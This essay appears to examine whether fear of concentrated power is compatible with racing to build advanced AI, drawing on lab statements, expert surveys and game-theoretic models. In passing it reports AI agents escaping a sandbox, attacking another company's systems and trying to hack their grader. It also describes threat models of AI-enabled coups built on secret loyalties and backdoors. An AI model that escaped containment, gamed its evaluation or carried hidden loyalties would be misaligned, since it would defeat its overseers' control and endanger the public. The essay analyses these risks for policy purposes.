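# Whether concern about AI concentration of power is compatible with accelerating AI development

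## The companies, their warnings and the question

In debates about artificial intelligence, concentration of power means that a few people, firms or governments can decide matters for everyone else without effective checks. The worry is much older than AI, but AI adds a way to gain power without the human cooperation this has always required. Anyone who wanted to seize a country illegally had to find soldiers who would follow orders and officials who would carry out policies, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the company Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. It argues that AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, which would remove the check.

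Anthropic itself builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Its main competitor, OpenAI, has voiced a similar fear, and both companies develop the technology about as fast as anyone. Critics see a contradiction in this, but Anthropic disagrees.

### The companies and the people

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, founded it as a non-profit in 2015 with Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. A foundation now oversees a company that sells AI products and takes investors' money. Sutskever was chief scientist until 2024, when Jakub Pachocki replaced him. Musk, who gave much of the early money, left the board in 2018 and later sued OpenAI in a case that went to trial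 in 2026.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he founded in 2021 with six others, most of them from OpenAI. He started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that he also came to see serious risks, and decided that their size depended on who built the technology and how. Anthropic was meant to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed.

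Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is best known in this field for open weights, meaning it has published the learned parameters of models so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify them. Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and it has been part of his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Chinese developers trail the leading American ones by some months. According to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026), nearly all the large Chinese developers publish their weights, whereas OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed and Anthropic has never published the weights of any model.

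### What they are trying to build

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each thinking at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies matter for the question of power because they give whoever controls the system something closer to a workforce than to a tool.

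Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, but nobody has fixed the point at which it begins. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be.

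Alignment is the unsolved problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. In August 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Pachocki wrote the following month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

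Alignment and concentration of power are different problems, although people often discuss them together. A perfectly aligned system does what its controllers want, whoever they are. Solving alignment could even make a power grab easier, because the system would reliably obey the person attempting it. This is presumably why Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

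### Why it costs so much

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training is the process of setting them. In its basic form, the computer gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that worked.

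By a common rule of thumb, the basic stage of training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in use at each step and *D* is the number of words or pieces of words in the training text. If *N* is one trillion and *D* is twenty trillion, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. (These are round numbers for illustration; companies rarely publish the real ones.) A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a top AI chip of 2023 manages in practice, would need about 9,500 years, while a hundred thousand of them would need five weeks. At about $30,000 each, those chips would cost $3 billion, and the company would still have to pay for buildings, electricity, staff and the experiments that come before the final run.

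Companies pay because the money has so far brought results. Amodei and several of his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that models get predictably better at almost every measured mental skill with more computing power and more training tasks. The sums have grown accordingly. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Few organisations can raise that much, so there would be few frontier developers even if none of them wanted power over anyone.

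AI now also speeds up the development of better AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors; in the extreme case, a system would design and build its successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines rather than their quality.

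One of the company's regular tests is more informative because its goal stays the same. A model must speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking it. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the program three times as fast on average. In April 2026 its successor made it 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People at Anthropic still choose most of the problems and judge which results to trust, and the company calls this the remaining gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

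### The warning and the act

In April 2026 Altman warned in *Our principles* that power might end up "held by a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". In September, three days after releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", an AI system that can help build more powerful ones. In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios described OpenAI as raising serious unresolved safety questions about such systems even as it announced its own.

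Anthropic's case is similar. Askell and Carlsmith write that the company is especially concerned about AI helping individuals or small groups gain "unprecedented and illegitimate forms of concentrated power". Meanwhile, Anthropic has increasingly handed its AI development to Claude, which it says "is speeding up our work". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the effect in November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. The evidence behind that estimate is mostly hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

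The two chief executives fear somewhat different people. Altman told a podcaster in August 2026 that fear of losing control of AI could itself lead to control by a few, because frightened people would give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. Amodei ranks authoritarian governments ahead of companies as a danger, but in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say. A month later he told another interviewer that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*.

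### Timeline, 2015 to December 2026

- December 2015: Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a non-profit.
- 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board. OpenAI publishes its Charter, which, in the summary of heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), promises that AGI should benefit everyone.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a profit-making arm with a cap on investors' returns.
- 2021: Amodei and six others found Anthropic.
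- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Musk founds xAI. In November OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within a week.
- 2024: Sutskever leaves OpenAI and starts a company called Safe Superintelligence. Musk sues OpenAI.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.
- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
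- June 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI each call for international coordination that could slow frontier AI. Both file confidentially to sell shares to the public.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. It also pauses training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escapes a training sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain it. Amodei calls for a slower pace. AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
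- November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading. Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on superintelligence.

No major developer had stopped building frontier models for good by early December 2026.

### Two separate questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that someone who fears concentrated power can have good reason to speed AI up, though their arguments differ. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Readers can check whether a worse developer would otherwise build powerful AI first, or whether competition spreads power, without knowing anything about the character of Altman or Amodei. If these premises hold,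 preventing concentrated power and accelerating AI are compatible, even if both men are privately indifferent to the danger.

Executives' motives for issuing these warnings are a separate question from whether the warnings are right. A chief executive can sincerely believe a bad argument, or repeat a good one because investors and regulators like to hear it. The Next Web, looking at the events of June 2026, found two readings plausible. The companies may want rules that bind their rivals as well as themselves, or they may be using the warnings to protect their reputations at no expense and without committing to anything. Amodei rejects the second reading and says that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company asking everyone to slow down was also winning the race.

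More public warnings will not settle whether the companies' concern is sincere, since a company that merely saw an advantage in sounding worried could publish much the same essay. Better evidence would be what the founders wrote in private, what the companies did when keeping a promise became expensive, and whether anyone outside their leadership has the power to stop them.

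## What concentrated power, acceleration and compatibility each mean

Anyone who claims that speed protects against concentrated power, or contributes to it, has to say which kind of speed and which kind of power they mean. Competition between AI companies could keep the market for models open while a government that uses those models escapes every check on its power. A slower industry could still have the same company in the lead.

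### Forms of concentrated power

Power is already unequal, but much of it remains spread out. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. It focuses mainly on an extreme in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Power can be concentrated in a broader sense long before then, if a few people decide for everyone else without effective checks.

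Checks on power matter as much as the number of people who hold it. A central bank board of about ten people sets interest rates for a whole country, but few would call this a dictatorship, because the legislature can change the board's mandate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, because safety depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold decision-makers to account.

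Market dominance is the easiest form to measure. Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed a score of 1,149 for the use of frontier models in July 2026, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. The shares come from OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to the model a customer picks, so they exclude people's direct use of ChatGPT or Claude.

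The market is much more concentrated further back in the supply chain. One company supplies about 86% of AI chips, and another, TSMC, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that combines logic and memory into a working chip. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu also found that model-making is concentrated when counted by country rather than by firm. The country-level score rose from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, as nearly all of the work came to be done in the United States and China.

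A usage index gives no weight to a model without customers. Yet the strongest model at a given time may be available only to its developer's staff, so control over access to the best models can tighten while the market still looks open. Those staff could then carry out large projects without the human cooperation such projects have always needed. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

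A power grab is a deliberate seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help with one. It focuses on three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Hadshar later wrote the 80,000 Hours overview, which describes how a coup might go.

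A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey that person instead of the law, then use them against the legislature. A company could build a hidden loyalty into its models. Because each generation of AI helps to make the next, that loyalty could pass to later models, including ones used by the armed forces. A handful of insiders could do this without their company's knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists instructions inserted by insiders, along with backdoors and cyberattacks, among the ways to capture an automated army. Someone with a large enough advantage in hacking could take control without a position inside any of these institutions.

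Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and the argument for taking the possibility seriously is based on how ordinary coups work. Ordinary coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the rest of the army stayed out of it. 80,000 Hours thinks armed forces will probably be careful with autonomous systems, but fears that rivalry between great powers could rush them. Even a successful coup would fall short of the most extreme concentration of power, since no single government makes all the important decisions today.

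Power can also pass to a few people without anyone seizing it. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens do the work and pay the taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would weaken, and strikes would do little damage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined voters accepting this because they are getting rich, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of public view. Amodei worries that the process has already begun. He estimates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune, about 2% of American output in its day, would equal $600 billion now. In January 2026 he put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion.

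In the most extreme economic version of concentrated power, one company or country outgrows everyone else. If its output grows at a continuous rate *g* and the rest of the world's at rate *r*, the ratio between the two multiplies by *e*^((*g* − *r*)*t*) over *t* years. A company or country that started with 1% of the world's output and grew 50 percentage points faster than the rest would hold 99% after about 18 years. It would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI for most of that time, which is one reason to doubt that it would get there. But it could get there without breaking any law or planning to. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei has spoken of "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading the fastest-growing AI companies.

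### Who might seize power

Amodei's list of possible culprits in *The Adolescence of Technology* starts with the Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are strong in AI come next. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but Amodei argues that a government could get around these safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. Autocracies that host large data centres but don't make frontier models are third, because their governments could seize the data centres and run the models there. AI companies come last. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do is illegal.

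The head of an AI company has an obvious interest in putting AI companies last, but the reason he gives is fair, at least as long as companies have no armies and courts can still enforce the law against them.

His ranking matters a great deal to the case for speed. An American lead protects people outside China if the Chinese government is the likeliest to seize power, but it gives a stronger tool to an American president or a San Francisco company if one of them is the likeliest. Amodei accepts part of this. He wants to arm democracies with AI but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he wants AI companies to promise that no single individual will use large amounts of computing power without accountability. He concedes that a balance of power between countries would not be enough, because each could still use its AI to oppress its own population.

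Safeguards that stop one group from seizing power can make it easier for another group to do so. For example, government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it may make it easier for the officials in charge of that oversight.

### Four kinds of acceleration

People who say that a company is accelerating AI may mean the pace of the frontier, which is how fast the best models become more capable, or the company's lead, which is how far ahead it is of the next developer in time or capability. Speed of release is separate from both and refers to how soon after training outsiders can use a model. Speed of spread is how soon others can do the same things without the original developer's permission.

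A public disagreement in September 2026 showed the difference between the pace of AI development and one developer's lead. Amodei asked the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, adding that progress would "still seem fast". Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race, which is a point about its lead. If every developer slowed equally, the pace would fall, but Anthropic could stay as many months ahead as before.

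The pace of AI development has several causes, and one can limit them separately. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November. Three concern risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with employee-level access. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and, separately, pacing the frontier. A company that obeyed only the speed limit could still raise the pace in other ways, such as by buying more chips.

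Release and spread are easy to confuse because both put AI into more hands. A company that sells access to a model on the day it finishes training has released it quickly, but it keeps the weights and can cut customers off. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Open weights have spread AI quickly. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, against 33% for all American developers, according to Akimitsu. Anyone who wants to run the weights still needs chips, and the supply of chips is concentrated.

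### Three senses of compatible

Two aims are consistent if some possible situation satisfies both. Keeping power spread out and improving AI quickly are consistent in this sense, since one can imagine a world with many strong developers, alert courts and rapid progress. But this is a weak test, because two aims can pass it even when pursuing one makes the other less likely, as with smoking and living to ninety.

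A stronger claim is that speed is a means of keeping power spread out. This is a claim about cause and effect. If *C* stands for how concentrated power ends up, it says that the expected value of *C* is lower when a developer speeds up than when it does not:

E[*C* | speeds up] < E[*C* | does not speed up]

The right-hand side is the difficult part, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. It also matters what "speeds up" covers. Amodei thinks that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. On this view, the best speed is somewhere between stopping and racing, and we can't determine it just from evidence that stopping would be bad. Nor can we determine it from Amodei's point that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI, which is a reason to take care rather than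 to choose a particular speed.

Compatibility can also mean that concern about concentrated power takes priority over speed when the two conflict. A surgeon paid for each operation may sincerely want healthy patients, and most of the operations may make patients healthier. To learn whether the surgeon cares more about health or fees, one would look at how the surgeon treats patients who would be better off without surgery. For an AI company, the equivalent is a situation in which keeping power spread out would mean losing its lead, revenue or control.

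### Five cases

The table shows how five courses of action would probably affect the four kinds of speed. Their effects on power are less straightforward.

| Case | Pace of the frontier | Lead | Release | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading firm publishes its weights | Same or faster | Shrinks with each publication | Fast | Fast |
| A firm stops selling but trains in secret | Continues out of sight | May grow unnoticed | Stops | Slows |
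| A government merges all projects | Could go either way | Ends between firms, may grow between countries | Government decides | Slows |
| A firm speeds up only safety research | About the same | About the same | Possibly sooner | About the same |
| A firm slows alone and a rival overtakes it | Little changed if rivals are close | Passes to the rival | Slower for this firm | Depends on the rival |

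The firm that publishes its model's weights comes closest to using acceleration to spread power. It gives up market dominance and exclusive access, and it cannot reverse the decision. But someone planning a coup can also use the weights, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing to help. Publication also doesn't help workers whose labour has lost its value, since a free model replaces them as readily as an expensive one.

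A firm that stops selling its models but keeps training new ones may have the best model in the world even though its market share, the usual measure of dominance, is zero. Its former customers may think it has stopped competing. Nobody outside the firm would be able to examine the model, so secret loyalties would be hardest to detect in this situation. The need for funding is a partial safeguard, because someone has to pay for the chips, but a rich parent company or a government could do so.

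In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government fears that China will catch up, so it places all American AI development under a nine-seat council of officials and executives. Apex gets three seats and supplies the computer systems. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council produces models that predict economic collapse, and the proposal to block it fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but have no need to, because their systems already shape every important decision.

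No step in this story is a coup, and each has a respectable reason. The merger even gives developers less incentive to skimp on safety, because they no longer compete at home. Whether a merger concentrates power depends on who the council answers to. Power would be less concentrated than in the story if a legislature could question and dissolve the council, using AI advice from another source.

A firm that speeds up only its safety research is hardly accelerating AI in the disputed sense, but that research could still make a power grab easier or harder. Better alignment could make one easier, partly because the system would obey and partly because people would have less reason to fear it. 80,000 Hours points out that this fear may deter people from attempting a power grab, since a misaligned AI might turn on them. Audits that look for hidden loyalties have the opposite effect, because they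 make tampering harder for both humans and AI systems. We therefore can't tell much about how a general promise to do more safety research would affect power without knowing which research it covers.

The firm that slows down alone shows its priority more clearly than the others do, because it gives up its lead, but this may not do any good. Power could end up more evenly spread if several rivals were close behind. If the only close rival was less scrupulous, slowing down has helped the wrong firm. A firm that races ahead may be keeping a worse rival from taking the lead, but it has given nobody a reason to think that this is why it races.

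### How experts rate centralised power and competition

A merged project would reduce competition but centralise power, so it matters how serious each danger is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about both. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others have written and may then revise their own answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

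The panel considered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would add practical, cost-effective measures.

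| | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, from 1 to 5, no new measures | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Chance of catastrophe, practical measures | 11% | 7% |

Without new measures, the two are level, given how much their intervals overlap. When the experts could name three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% named power centralisation, and they named only weapons and cyberattacks more often.

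The percentages call for some caution because many of the experts had put themselves forward, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do. The category is also broader than its short name suggests, because it includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert who expected inequality to cause $100 billion in losses could have rated the risk catastrophic without having a coup in mind.

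Practical measures took about ten points off the risk from competition and seven off the risk from centralised power. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger drops may only reflect higher starting points, but centralised power started higher and fell less. Another reason may be that, as the experts described in their written comments, the causes reinforce one another: computing power is cheaper at scale, access to the best models helps a company build better ones, and commercial success brings political influence. A developer's safety team can do little about any of these, and Saeri and colleagues assign them to competition policy, labour protection and public governance.

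## The argument that a worse actor would otherwise get there first

AI developers have not waited for governments to contain the race. Several of their founders joined it because they believed somebody worse would win if they stayed out. The full argument has four premises.

1. Powerful AI will arrive soon whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain outsized power.
3. We would use that power better than whoever would otherwise be first.
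4. Our joining does not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

"We" can be a company or a country. Suppose that joining lowers the chance of a worse rival coming first by *d*. Let *H*(rival) and *H*(us) be the expected harm if the rival or the newcomer wins, and let *A* be the extra harm from everyone moving faster. Joining then does good if

*d* × (*H*(rival) − *H*(us)) > *A*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the race cuts the rival's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, and that the chance of a win ending in dictatorship is 30% for the rival and 10% for the newcomer. Before counting the effect of extra speed, joining lowers the risk of dictatorship by 0.2 × 0.2, or four percentage points. If the extra speed raised the risk of an equally bad outcome by five points, the newcomer should have stayed out, even though it was the better actor.

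### A chain of laboratories

Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory working towards AGI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI the next year, partly to stop Google from getting there first, as their private emails show. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that around 2017 OpenAI concluded that progress came mainly from computing power and sought much more of it than originally planned. Its leaders believed that this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI would affect the world. Google had kept similar chatbots mostly in-house, but announced one of its own about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

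According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its rate of progress alarmed them. Amodei now says the plan was for Anthropic to develop good practices that rivals would copy, making the total risk smaller than if the company did not exist. He says the plan was never to build safe AI faster than others could build unsafe AI. He admits to a tension in this, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

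Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months. He incorporated xAI the same month and presented it as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising that its first product would be superintelligence so that commercial pressure would not rush the work.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each gave customers another supplier, which made the market for models less concentrated. xAI may not have made power in general less concentrated, since it now belongs to SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls. Safe Superintelligence adds no competition to the market while it has nothing to sell. Nobody can know how much OpenAI sped up AI development, since Google might have scaled up anyway. But founders who claim that their laboratory has a large effect on who leads in AI cannot easily claim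 that it has a negligible effect on the pace of development, because a laboratory strong enough to beat Google would also push Google to move faster.

The chain is also relevant to the premise that the newcomer is better. OpenAI's founders thought AI would be safer with them than with Google, but within six years some of the people who knew OpenAI best had decided that it needed a counterweight too.

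### The China version

When people make this argument about countries, the worse actor they name is usually China. Altman was making it by 2017. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

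Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives a much fuller version of the argument and describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports, and by 2028 its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and the Communist Party uses their models for hacking and for repression that no longer depends on human enforcers. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and intercepted communications.

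Another part of the argument is that Chinese developers would probably be less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. American government testers also tried a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around a model's refusals. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

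Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and it attributes the lead to chips. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Chinese laboratories partly make up for the shortage by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and training their own models on the answers of better American ones, which is called distillation.

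Distillation casts doubt on the premise that joining the race does not speed it up. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, every better American model gives Chinese laboratories a better model to distill from. The essay *America First* concludes that American companies might be able to slow down together and still keep their lead, though it calls this idea speculation.

The China argument also does little to justify any particular American company. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that three to five companies in the United States could build models at or near the frontier, compared with one in China. Without Anthropic, there would still have been at least two American companies. An American who fears Beijing has good reason to want an American lead, but much less reason to care whether there is a fourth or fifth American laboratory.

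### Whether it would happen anyway

In January 2026 Amodei called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* treats this sense of inevitability as a story that benefits American AI firms, because a national contest brings them government patronage. The story could benefit them and still be true. But even if someone will eventually build powerful AI, the date is not fixed, and Amodei's own call for a slower pace assumes that companies and governments can change it. Since very few organisations can pay for a frontier model, each has more influence over the date than a company in an ordinary industry would.

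The national argument holds only if a rival is racing or soon will be, and there is little sign that China's government is racing to AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI plan, which is mainly about getting AI into factories and services. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

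Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar view of China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Both accounts draw heavily on the work of one researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are less independent than they look. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who had advised Biden's White House on technology, told the Senate that Beijing knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up with and overtake the United States. He may be right about the resources even if Beijing wants them for factories rather than superintelligence. Beijing could also change its mind before outsiders noticed.

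The Manhattan Project is a cautionary example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building one, but nearly everyone else stayed. By then the project had enough momentum to continue without the German threat.

### What the winner would hold

If the first to build powerful AI gains outsized power, then a developer that joins the race to prevent concentrated power will end up holding that power itself if it wins. There is less reason to hurry if being first does not bring such power, because losing would then be bearable.

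Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that coming first would be enough to secure a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead, in technology and overall, large enough to dominate the world. If capability rises in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A rival could stay close by stealing the weights of the leader's models, and they think no major laboratory can yet stop a determined state from doing this. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Recursive self-improvement might open a wide gap quickly, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result.

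Anthropic takes a position in between. It says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it wants democracies to have a lead big enough to deter aggression and shape the rules. This is coherent, but the lead must be large without being decisive, and Anthropic expects the advantage to compound as models help build their successors. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on. He asks which capabilities the lead should be in, how big it should be, how long it should last, and why Americans should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

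Whether "we" would use the power better depends on who "we" are. An elected government does differ from the Chinese Communist Party, as anyone can check by looking at elections, courts and newspapers. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about alignment.

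The differences between American companies are smaller and harder to see from outside. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He is one person, though he had worked at both. Even a founder who is right about the company today can't guarantee what its character will be when powerful AI arrives, which is when it matters. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit with no investors to satisfy.

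### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to refute the argument for racing while granting most of what its supporters believe. They ask only whether racing serves a country's own interests. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive one's decisions, which implies refusing to slow down and trying to slow competitors.

They start from the payoffs that a supporter would assign and revise them in three steps. The numbers below are what one country receives.

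| | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporter's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The supporter's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

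The first revision reflects several dangers. Misaligned AI could take over, a well-aligned system could help someone seize power, and a country about to lose the race might start a war. Solving alignment would not remove the last two. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Laws and treaties take time too, and better AI can speed them up only so much.

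The next revision matters less than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once the prize for racing alone falls to 3, and strictly speaking they are right. But racing still does no worse if the rival holds back, and it does better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race anyway. Their case therefore rests on the last row. There the best move is to do whatever the rival does, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back is better when

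5(1 − *p*) > 3(1 − *p*) + *p*

which means when *p* is below two-thirds. Only the order of the payoffs is meant seriously, so the threshold is no more than an illustration. It does show that the decision turns on how likely the rival is to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that holding back makes this less likely. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. War could start through miscalculation, since AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles and each side might think itself stronger. It could also start because one side feared being left behind permanently. A deliberate attack on data centres seems unlikely because both countries have nuclear weapons, but a crisis is plausible in Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's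 advanced chips.

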